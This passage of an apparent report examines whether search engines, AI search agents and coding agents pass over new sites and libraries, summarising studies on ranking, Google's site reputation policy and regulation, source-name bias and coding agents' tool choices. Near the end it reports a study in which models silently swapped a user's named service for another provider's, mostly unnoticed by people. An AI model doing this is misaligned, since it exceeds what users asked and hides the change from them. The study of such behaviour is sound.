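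Cho and Roy fitted the link-following version of their model to Google's own growth from 1998. The fit required an initial following of one user in 200,000, which they suggest was unusually high because many Stanford University pages linked to Google.

### Why varied searches help

In the model, the search engine always returns the same pages in the same order. This is a fair approximation for a single query, such as Cho and Roy's example, "XML", but people search for millions of different things.

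Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, compared links and traffic for 28,164 sites. If search worked as Cho and Roy assumed, heavily linked sites should have had a huge advantage in traffic. They had less of an advantage than they would have had if everybody had simply followed links:

| | Visits to a site with ten times as many links |
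|---|---|
| Predicted if people only follow links | 10 times as many |
| Predicted if people only search | 63 to 178 times as many |
| Observed over much of the range | About 6 times as many |

Fortunato and colleagues explain this by the variety of searches. Suppose each query matches one page in 1,000, at random, and the search engine ranks the matches by how many links they have. The 500th most-linked page on the web comes first in about 61% of the searches it matches, because usually none of the 499 pages with more links match the same query. The 5,000th comes first in fewer than 1%. When the researchers simulated 4.5 million queries with a realistic mix of broad and narrow ones, the resulting traffic closely resembled the observed traffic.

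The evidence is weakest for newcomers. The simulation didn't cover the sites with the fewest links, although the researchers suggest a correction that could extend it. They also compared sites at one point in time and didn't follow new ones as they grew. Their traffic data came from users of a toolbar made by the company Alexa, and those users may not have been typical of people on the web.

Both studies can be right, because they cover different kinds of competition. The invoice library's documentation could do well in a search for "read scanned Portuguese invoices in Python", which few pages match. In a search for "invoice library", it competes with every incumbent and has the problem Cho and Roy describe. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* proposes partly random rankings as a remedy for the second case.

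### What Google records about a site

Google's ranking now uses much more than links, and outsiders know only parts of it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) mentions "site-wide signals" and describes systems that stop a section of a site from getting a boost just because of the main site's reputation. The need for such systems suggests that a site's reputation can help its pages rank.

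Internal Google documentation that leaked in May 2024 lists a field called siteAuthority and another called hostAge, which records when Google first saw a site. Google staff had denied that new sites go into a "sandbox", a kind of probation with low rankings. According to the leaked description, Google uses hostAge "to sandbox fresh spam", which is narrower than holding back every new site. Google could still hold back an honest new site if it mistook the site for spam. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned people not to draw conclusions from incomplete or outdated information. The documents don't show how much weight each field has, and a field can exist without affecting rankings.

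The US government's antitrust case against Google provides better evidence of what Google uses to rank results. In 2023, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified about Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of data on which results people clicked. A new page has no click history, though its rivals won't have much either for rare queries. The court file also includes notes from a 2025 interview with a Google engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, who described a quality score that depends mostly on the site rather than the query.

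So a new page on an established site probably starts with an advantage, much as a large company's new library does on Context7. Neither the leak nor the testimony shows how large that advantage is.

### How much search traffic have small publishers lost?

Small publishers have lost a much larger share of their search traffic than large ones. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) gives these figures for publishers that use the company's analytics:

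| Average daily page views | Change in page views from search |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| More than 100,000 | −22% |

It is unclear whether the changes occurred over one year or two. Chartbeat labels them as year-over-year, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which reports data obtained from Chartbeat, describes them as changes over two years.

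Chartbeat also doesn't say when it measured each site's size. A site that fell from 12,000 daily views to 6,000 would count as medium before the fall and small after it. If Chartbeat grouped sites by their later size, the small group would include sites that became small by losing traffic, which would make the group's average loss look worse.

These publishers are small but not necessarily new. The local news site with 200 subscribers would probably be too small to appear in the table.

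Other data confirm a recent fall in search traffic, but not the gap between large and small publishers. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. A few months earlier, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) had reported stable traffic from Google to 565 American and British news sites. Those data included visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, and came too early to capture much of the decline, which Chartbeat says came mostly after the middle of 2025.

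A fall in search traffic can have three causes, which correspond to the three parts of this formula:

visits = searches × appearances per search × clicks per appearance

Falling demand reduces the number of searches. Ranking changes mainly make a site appear less often or lower on the page. AI answers reduce clicks because Google now puts an answer above many results, and some readers need nothing more.

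Suppose a site loses 60% of its visits while searches on its topics fall by 10% and clicks per appearance fall by 30%. Its appearances per search must then have fallen by about 37%, which suggests a ranking change. If clicks per appearance had fallen by 55% instead, the site could have lost the same number of visits with almost no change in its appearances per search. Publishers can look up their appearances, clicks and average position in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. Chartbeat's figures cover only visits, so they can't be used to separate the causes.

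Falling demand probably accounts for little of the 60%. Total page views across Chartbeat's network fell by only about 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year full of elections. However, that total includes readers who didn't come from search. People who ask ChatGPT instead of Google also reduce the number of searches, and they seldom end up on publishers' sites. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still brought less than 1% of the total.

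AI answers could also hurt small publishers more than large ones even if the ranking is unbiased. Many people reach a famous newspaper by typing its name into Google, and an AI answer doesn't replace the newspaper. A small gardening site depends more on people searching for things like when to prune roses, which an AI answer can tell them. Chartbeat also attributes large publishers' advantage to brand recognition and direct relationships with readers, though it measured publishers' size, not how well readers knew them.

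### The helpful-content updates

Google's helpful-content updates are a clearer example of a ranking change. In August 2022, Google introduced a system to detect sites with a lot of content written mainly to attract search traffic. The system applied to whole sites, so a good page could rank lower because of weak pages elsewhere on the site.

Many independent publishers reported severe losses after an update in September 2023. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost more than 90% of its search traffic. It complained that big media brands ranked above it with recommendations for products they hadn't properly tested.

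Google made the system part of its main ranking in March 2024 and said its changes that spring had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That August it released another update, which it said took creators' feedback into account and aimed to show more small and independent sites that are useful.

Search results can improve on average while good small sites disappear from them, so Google's 45% figure doesn't refute HouseFresh's complaint. HouseFresh's experience also doesn't show how small sites fared in general, because other sites took its places, and some of them may have belonged to small publishers who had no reason to complain. It would be more informative to have people rate pages from a random sample of small sites without seeing the sites' names, then check whether the highly rated sites lost traffic.

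Google also warned that, under the original system, a site might need months to recover after removing its unhelpful pages. A publisher in that position might be tempted to start again on a new domain, which is a form of whitewashing and gives Google a reason to distrust new domains.

### Renting a good name

If a site's reputation raises the ranking of all its pages, the owner can charge other companies to publish there. Suppose a coupon page would earn $500 a month on a new domain and $20,000 on a well-known newspaper's site. The coupon company could pay the newspaper up to $19,500 a month and still earn at least as much as it would on the new domain, while an independent coupon site with better offers might never be seen.

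Google calls this site reputation abuse and banned it in March 2024. The policy covers third-party pages that a site publishes to exploit its own ranking signals. In November 2024, Google added that such pages are banned even if the host supervises the content or partly owns the business behind it. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission on sales, don't break the rule by themselves.

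Google's advice on moving banned content shows that the rule is about reputation more than quality. Moving a page to another established site may break the rule again, but moving it to a new domain is "far less likely to be an issue" because a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

The policy should help independent newcomers that compete with rented pages, but it can also hurt publishers that depend on income from those pages. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that publishers argue sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are ordinary sources of revenue, and that a penalty can remove a publisher from search almost overnight.

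### What changed in Europe

The European Commission opened an investigation into the policy in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation Into Google's Search Policy* explains that the act requires Google to apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to search ranking. Google offered changes in May 2026, and on August 30 it stopped applying its manual penalties under this policy to searches in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

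According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties will still affect results for people searching from outside the EEA. For people searching from within the EEA, Google may instead separate the affected section so that, over time, it ranks independently of the rest of the site. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares this separation to withdrawing a subsidy.

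Suppose the newspaper's coupon section would score 40 as a separate site but scores 70 because of the newspaper's reputation. Ranking the section separately would return it to 40, the same score as an equally good newcomer. A penalty might lower it to 10, which would punish the publisher but isn't needed for fair competition. Separation therefore seems the better remedy if it works, although Google says only that it "may" happen and gives no timetable.

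*Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, warns that weakening the policy could let more low-quality pages profit from reputable sites' rankings. It gives no measurements, but because the policy differs by region, researchers could run the same searches from Berlin and Boston and compare the quality of the results.

The Commission welcomed what it called the policy's "repeal" and said it would monitor the new version, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. This does not formally close the case. The change mostly helps publishers that already have a reputation to rent out, so a new local news site gains little from it directly.

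### Britain's rules and the right to complain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went beyond this one policy in June 2026, when it ordered Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, and to be more open about how it ranks them (CMA, *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). Google has until December 17, 2026 to comply (CMA, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026).

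The CMA's *Fair ranking CR final decision* covers a new local news site because it counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher. But the rule may not remove the site's disadvantage, because a link count can still favor incumbents even if it is objective and Google applies it to everyone in the same way.

The CMA also allows Google up to six months to test new features on live searches when necessary. Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* quotes a publishers' association that thinks this gives Google too much freedom. A small publisher that depends on search could run out of money in that time.

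A separate British order, described in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), covers AI answers rather than ranking. It requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI.

What a small publisher can do about lost traffic depends on how Google caused the loss:

| What happened | What the publisher can do |
|---|---|
| A Google reviewer penalized part of the site under the reputation policy | Ask Google to reconsider, then go to mediation if the site is eligible |
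| Google manually removed the site from its index | Ask Google to reconsider; under the British rules, use a dispute settlement process as well |
| An automatic update lowered the site's ranking | Improve the site and wait; in Britain, also report the problem to the CMA |

The dispute process in the middle row comes from the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*. Google tells owners about manual penalties through Search Console, so they know there is a decision to challenge. It doesn't notify them individually about automatic changes, and its reconsideration process doesn't cover those changes. British businesses told the CMA that they had no effective way to raise such problems with Google, according to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*. A new site that has never ranked well is in an even weaker position, because it can't easily show a loss without earlier traffic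 to compare with.

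## Do AI agents pass over unknown sources?

When an AI agent searches the web, it chooses among the results it receives, so it can still pass over a new site that appears in them. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same content under different names and recording which version it picks.

### The same article under two names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models from six developers chose between news stories, research papers and products. For news, the researchers wrote pairs of stories with the same meaning in different words, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked the models which story had the higher journalistic standards. They also controlled for the order of the two stories. A model that chose by content alone would pick each outlet about half the time.

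Source names had a large effect on the models' choices, and the effect varied by subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. So the models used a source's name as a sign of expertise. That might help a specialist newcomer, but only if the model has information about the newcomer's specialty.

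Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with facts about the sources. Models consistently favored journals with a higher citation index. Results for follower counts were mixed, and some models preferred sources with fewer followers. GPT-4.1-Mini favored smaller followings when asked directly but larger ones when choosing between articles. Models also reacted differently to a source's age depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since. It's therefore hard to predict from these results how a model would treat a new outlet.

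In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a more consistent preference for popularity. They gave 13 models 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products, attributed to invented sources. All 13 models leaned toward newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers, and favored a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". The results may differ from Khan's because Schuster and colleagues asked which fact was right, while Khan and colleagues asked which article was better.

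Repeating a claim from a less credible source could make the models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one. This helps spammers, who can repeat a claim across a hundred pages, more than it helps an honest newcomer with a single page.

### What happens in a real search

These experiments used prepared pairs. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 mostly newer models run their own web searches for 4,822 requests, covering shopping, hotels and academic papers. The method had five steps:

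1. The agent wrote a query, received up to ten results and selected any number to show the user. It saw each result's title, web address and a short extract, but couldn't open the page.
2. A separate model, which couldn't see the source, marked which of the user's requirements each result met.
3. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements.
4. They repeated each choice with the list rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared the paired results at the same position.
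5. They combined the comparisons into a score for each site, using a statistical model similar to chess ratings. A score of +10 means that agents would select a site's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average rated site.

All 12 models favored Walmart and the research archive arXiv. Ten favored Booking.com, while half disfavored its rival Expedia. Facebook scored between −19 and −52 for hotels, so being famous is not enough for models to favor a source.

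Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other did, plus one more. They counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the agent chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | Disfavored | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavored | Favored | 2% |

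Agents usually chose a worse item on a favored site over a better one on a disfavored site. When Song and colleagues paired each kind of site with neutral ones, they found that a bad reputation generally hurt more than a good one helped.

However, the 68% doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Two hotels can both meet the requirement "near the station" while one has a much more convincing description. If a site's descriptions are usually better in ways the judging model doesn't record, the site will look favored even if the agent ignores its name.

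### Hiding and swapping the names

Song and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the effect of a source's name from that of the item itself. In one, they removed web addresses and source names from the saved search results, then restored them. Restoring them raised the average score of favored sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of disfavored sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models in this test, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

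In the other test, they took one item from a favored site and one from a disfavored site, both meeting the same requirements, and swapped the web addresses. They showed each version in both orders, so every item appeared under both addresses and in both positions. The table shows how much more often agents chose an item when it had the favored site's address:

| Type of search | Range across the 12 models, in percentage points |
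|---|---|
| Shopping | 19 to 65 |
| Hotels | 3 to 24 |
| Academic papers | 9 to 21 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, chose a product 63.5% of the time when it appeared under a favored address and 36.5% of the time when it appeared under a disfavored one. The effect went in the same direction for every model and every type of search, though three of the hotel results could be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the name itself affects the choice.

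### Where the preference may come from

One of the two causes Song and colleagues propose is that a model learns during training to use the source as a shortcut. If one shop's products are usually better in the training examples, the model may learn to choose by shop instead of checking the product.

To test this, they trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labeled with invented shop names, rewarding the models for choosing the better product. Before training, the models chose almost evenly between shops when the products were equally good. After training, they chose a shop 70–75% of the time if it had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, and 25–29% of the time if it had the better product in only 20%.

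The same method could weaken an existing preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, that share fell to 50–52%.

The experiment shows that training can create such a preference, but not that commercial models got theirs this way. The preferences have some basis in quality. Among the 20 sites that each model saw most often, those whose items met more requirements on average also tended to score higher. An agent that relies on this pattern judges a product by the others on its site, so a good product on a weak site loses out.

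The other proposed cause is missing information. If a user wants a shirt for under $50 and neither extract mentions a price, the agent may assume that Walmart is cheaper. In one example, an agent gave "typical Walmart pricing" as its reason. Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products and measured how often agents still chose the one from the favored site:

| Model | Price missing | Same price shown for both |
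|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |

Price had a large effect on two of the models and a small effect on the other three. A site can improve its chances by putting the facts users ask for where an agent will see them, but this may not be enough to make up for a little-known name. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences between the products.

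Telling the agent that a site's address had nothing to do with price changed the result by at most 1.3 points. Khan and colleagues likewise found that telling models not to favor any news source did little, and sometimes made the skew worse. But telling the agent to assume that the disfavored shop was usually cheap reduced the favored shop's share by 7 to 23 points. That instruction replaces one assumption with another, and whoever writes it has to know which shop the agent disfavors.

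Telling the agent what to look for is more promising. When Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between Amazon sellers, few of which are widely known, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time. When told to put price first, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time. A new seller can compete on price from its first day, before it has had time to collect ratings and reviews.

### Being disfavored is different from being new

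None of these results measures a penalty for being new. Song and colleagues gave a site its own score only if it appeared in at least 15 matched pairs for a given model and type of search. They treated all rarer sites as a single site with one rating, and dropped comparisons between two of them. The study therefore shows preferences among fairly familiar sites. A shop that opened last month would probably be grouped with obscure shops that have existed for 20 years.

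The training experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it compared invented shops only with each other. A model might treat an unfamiliar name as worse than Expedia or as better than Facebook. If a site launched after the model's training ended, the model has learned no good or bad associations with it.

Schuster and colleagues come closest to testing newcomers, since they invented their sources and varied how popular those sources were. But they didn't vary how long a newspaper had existed, and circulation is only one part of a track record.

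### An experiment that would measure the penalty

To test this directly, researchers could write several versions of the invoice library's documentation with the same content but different invented names. They would assign each name a history at random, so that no history always went with the better-sounding name. They would vary age and popularity separately and compare every version with the same rival, presenting the pair in both orders.

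Suppose agents chose the library this often:

| | Two weeks old | Ten years old |
|---|---|---|
| 50 users | 30% | 35% |
| 50,000 users | 50% | 55% |

In these invented results, agents choose a library 5 percentage points less often if it is new and 20 points less often if it is little used. A new library that gained users quickly would then be chosen almost as often as an old one. If the two effects were swapped, its author could do little except wait. Researchers would need about 1,600 independent choices in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 5 points between two cells.

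Three additions would make the test more useful:

- **A real, well-known name** with the same stated age and popularity as one of the invented names. Any difference would show how much the model relies on what it learned about the name in training.
- **A trust score that researchers switch on and off**, such as Context7's reputation label. This would separate the harm that a gate adds from the preference a model already has.
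- **A better newcomer**, which meets one or two more requirements than its rival. This would show how much better a new library has to be to win as often as an established one.

The agent should also be able to open pages and run code, which Song and colleagues' agents couldn't do. A preference based on names may shrink when the agent can examine the source itself.

### Does AI search cite a narrower range of sites?

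A site appears in an AI answer only if the search finds it and the model then uses it. Song and colleagues studied the second step. Citation studies measure the combined result of both steps, and their findings at first seem to conflict.

News studies find that AI systems cite a few outlets very heavily. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from real conversations with systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% were to news sites, and a small number of outlets received a disproportionate share of those. OpenAI's systems cited Reuters most, Google's cited India's indiatimes.com most, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most. An outlet that one system rarely cites may therefore be cited more often by another.

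Yang didn't run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, and notes that earlier studies found news results concentrated there too. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with the outlets' web traffic and found citations 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated, depending on the system. Traffic includes readers who go straight to a favorite site, so the result doesn't show whether AI search is narrower than ordinary search.

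Direct comparisons mostly suggest that AI search engines pass over unknown sources less than ordinary search does. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines, Google and Bing. The AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites, and 37% of the sites in the study appeared only in AI results.

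Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared three Google products: ordinary search, the AI Overviews that appear above it, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search turned on. The table shows how often their sources were among the 1,000 most popular sites on the web:

| | Ordinary search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
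| Top-ranked source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Gemini differs partly because of publishers' choices. It never cited 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times* and the BBC, all of which block the Google crawler that controls this use of their pages. But Grossman and colleagues found that both AI products cited popular sites less often even after allowing for blocking and type of site.

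The choice of AI system also matters. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI systems. GPT-4o with search as an optional tool looks either more or less open to small sites than Google, depending on the measure. About 19% of the sites it cited were outside the million most visited, compared with 11% for Google. But among sites inside the top million, its typical choice was more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352. The median rank for Perplexity's Sonar was 5,647.

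Concentration is also different from popularity. Suppose one search engine divides its citations equally among ten famous sites, while another gives half to a single obscure site and 1% each to 50 other obscure ones. The second engine cites more sites, and less popular ones, but its citations are more concentrated. On the index Carragher uses, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, it scores 2,550 and the first engine scores 1,000. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found a similar mix in real AI search engines, which cite a fairly small set of sites again and again and a large number of others very rarely.

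Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI search may reach less popular sites because it often splits a question into several narrower searches. This fits Fortunato and colleagues' finding that varied searches help less-linked sites. The model may still select familiar names more often, but from a wider range of results.

A larger share of citations doesn't necessarily mean more appearances for little-known sites, because AI answers cite fewer sites than ordinary results pages list. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 3.4 sites per AI answer and 7.3 per page of ordinary results. If little-known sites made up 10% of the sites in ordinary results and 20% of those in AI answers, they would average 0.73 appearances per results page and 0.68 per AI answer.

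Those little-known sites also aren't necessarily new, since a site outside the top million may be 15 years old. Grossman and colleagues released their processed data, so other researchers could look up when each site's domain was registered and check whether sites less than a year old appear more or less often in AI answers than in ordinary results for the same queries.

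## Do coding agents keep new open-source projects from gaining users?

When a coding agent installs a library, the library becomes part of the program, and whoever works on the code next will probably keep using it. A few agents make most of these choices. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of coding agent adoption. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes to Claude Code alone 83% of the public GitHub code changes that the report could trace to an agent, although it counts different agents' work in different units.

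A good new library can miss out for three reasons:

| Cause | What happens to the invoice library | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model hasn't seen it | The agent never thinks of it | A search, or a newer model |
| The model writes worse code with it | The agent tries it, gets errors and may switch to a rival | Documentation and examples |
| A score or rule screens it out | The agent finds it but can't use it, or ranks it low | More stars, or an exception |

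Only the last of these is a reputation gate, but all three favor established projects, which have had years to collect stars and accumulate example code online.

The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose an agent proposes the invoice library in 2% of the projects where it would fit and gets it working in 80% of those, and half of all users work for companies whose filters exclude it. The library is then used in 0.8% of suitable projects. Removing every filter would double that to 1.6%. If the agent instead proposed the library in 20% of suitable projects, the figure would be 8% even with the filters in place.

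### Where models write worse code

Gu, Liang and colleagues tested the second cause in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), named after the tendency of the rich to get richer. They asked five models to solve 3,011 puzzles from LeetCode, a website that checks solutions automatically, in each of nine programming languages. The table shows how often three of the models passed on the first attempt. The languages' popularity ranks come from the June 2025 TIOBE index.

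| Language | Popularity rank | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% | 68% | 42% |
| Java | 4 | 79% | 69% | 45% |
| Go | 7 | 77% | 50% | 39% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% | 52% | 24% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| Racket | Unranked | 21% | 17% | 2% |

In Erlang and Racket, most failed solutions didn't compile. Some of these failures may be due to formatting. A fifth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no Erlang solutions accepted, even for the easy puzzles, possibly because it kept making the same formatting mistake in its answers. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well in Rust as in Python, so a good model can handle a language that isn't among the most popular.

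Gu and colleagues then tested frameworks, the large libraries that give a program its basic structure. They asked three coding tools, running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a movie ticket system, with each of six framework combinations. The experimenter wrote no code and only pasted back error messages until the application worked or the attempts ran out. The tools completed most of the applications with React and Express, Vue and Spring, or Django, often within three attempts. Many applications built with Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and Actix, took more than five attempts or never worked.

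In a second set of eight tasks, including a chat server and a job queue, mainstream combinations needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten.

Star counts don't explain these results well. Gu and colleagues report that FastAPI had more GitHub stars than Django (89,400 compared with about 85,000) but far fewer questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow (over 20,000 compared with over 100,000). It would pass any star minimum that Django passes, yet the tools had more trouble with the combination that included FastAPI. Current popularity may matter less than the amount of example code and discussion on the web, and a new library has very little of either.

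Gu and colleagues suggest a loop in which programmers move to technologies that AI handles well and write more code with them, which gives the next models more to learn from. They measured only the first step, the gap in success rates. Niche technologies also aren't necessarily new; Erlang, for example, is older than Java.

### What models choose when nobody names a library

Gu and colleagues' prompts named the language or framework, so the results measure skill. *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined which libraries and languages eight models choose for themselves. The models used popular libraries such as NumPy, which does numerical calculations, and in up to 45% of cases the library wasn't needed and the reference solution didn't use it. When asked for the initial code for projects that had to run very fast, for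 which Python isn't the best language, the models still chose Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust.

In the 2025 version of the paper, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of varied tasks, which leaves little room for new ones. But the 45% figure doesn't measure how often models pass over new libraries, because a model that uses NumPy to average five numbers is using it in place of a line of plain Python, not a rival library.

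Agents working on real projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* counted 3,988 different outside libraries in agents' code. Much of that variety probably came from people, because an agent working on an existing program tends to use the libraries already there. The 2,128 dependencies that agents added themselves, in 345 code changes, are more informative. They included 1,119 different libraries, though a few changes that set up entire new projects accounted for much of the variety. The most common additions were mainly tools for testing and development. All the projects had more than 100 stars, so the study provides little evidence about what agents do in a beginner's first project.

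### Claude Code's favorites

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested which tools a coding agent picks when the user doesn't name one. Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, a company that studies these choices. They set up four small projects, including an invoice manager, and made requests such as "add user authentication" or "how do i deploy this?" The requests covered 20 kinds of tool. They ran each request three times with each of three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), resetting the project every time. Of 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear first choice.

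In some categories, Claude Code nearly always chose the same tool. It chose GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94% of cases, Stripe for payments in 91%, and shadcn/ui for interface components in 90%. A larger study by the marketing firm Armature found a similar pattern. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) says the study covered 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and Enterprise DNA reports that the agents chose Stripe in nine out of ten payment cases.

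Fame alone didn't win, though. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's state, was never Claude Code's first choice, although the agent mentioned it 23 times. In several categories, the newest of the three models moved away from older tools:

| Task | Older tool, Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Newer tool, Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Database access in JavaScript | Prisma (2019): 79% → 0% | Drizzle (2022): 21% → 100% |
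| Caching in Next.js | Redis (2009): 46% → 0% | Next.js Cache (2023): 31% → 54% |
| Background jobs in JavaScript | BullMQ (2019): 50% → 40% | Inngest (2022): 40% → 50% |

Each percentage is based on few answers. The last row has only about ten, so the change there could be a single answer. The change from Prisma to Drizzle is too large to explain that way, and it shows that a newer project can overtake an incumbent in an agent's choices within one or two model releases. But Drizzle was more than three years old by then, which was plenty of time to become well known among programmers. None of the newer tools in the table was in the invoice library's position.

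Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether a tool wins because it is better or because it appears more often in training data. The choice of agent also matters. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code the same requests in 12 categories. The agents had the same favorite in seven categories, and in six of those it was to write custom code. Claude Code recommended Bun, a system for running JavaScript that Anthropic had acquired, in 19 of 30 answers, while Codex recommended it in four. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI had acquired, for 27% of requests to switch features on and off. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers to those requests but never chose it. Ong warns that the gaps don't prove deliberate favoritism. They do show that a tool can be in a model's training data and still not be recommended.

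### Competing with code the agent writes itself

In the February study, Claude Code wrote its own solution in 12% of its choices. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the requests on two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It found that the share of custom code had risen from 11% with Sonnet 4.5 to about 21% with both newer models. For caching, which means storing recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, custom code rose from 0% of Sonnet 4.5's choices to 57% of Fable 5's.

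Agents that write their own code could hurt new libraries more than any rival library does. If the invoice library did something small, such as reading dates from a standard form, an agent could write the same function in a minute. The user would benefit from not having to keep a dependency up to date, so some of the lost adoption would be fair. A library that handles thousands of odd invoice layouts is much harder to replace.

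Incumbents also have an advantage when the agent writes its own code, because it may name a product that the user could switch to later, and it can't name a newcomer it has no information about. Fable 5 named such a product in 53 of its 163 custom solutions. It named Redis in all 16 of its homemade caches.

Small open-source projects may have one advantage over hosted services, because an agent can install a free library from npm or PyPI without asking anyone to sign up. In one answer, Fable 5 explained that it had written its own login system because the hosted service Supabase needs an account and keys that only the user can create.

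Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that want agents to choose their products, so it benefits if these choices look important. Its published counts are still useful because it describes its method and explains how to recalculate the Fable results from the raw files.

### When the user names the library

An agent that would never suggest the invoice library may still use it well when asked. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) reports excellent results with brand-new tools after telling the agent to read their built-in help first, despite having expected coding agents to push programmers toward old, familiar tools. Agents also worked well in existing programs that used private or very new libraries, because they could study the surrounding code, run what they had written and fix the errors.

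Willison's observations are those of one experienced programmer using familiar tools, and they don't necessarily conflict with Gu and colleagues' results. The coding tools in their framework tests ran older models and started with only the requirements and the frameworks' names, while Willison's agents had instructions or working examples to read. A new project can supply both instructions and examples. Willison notes that Remotion, Supabase, Vercel and Prisma already publish official skills for agents.

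Naming a tool doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep it. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models code that already used a particular service and asked them to debug, translate or extend it. In 2% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service with another provider's. In a separate test with people, 87% didn't notice such a switch. On a smaller set of prompts that included many known problem cases, an explicit instruction to keep the original service cut GPT-4o's replacement rate from 27% to 7.5%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

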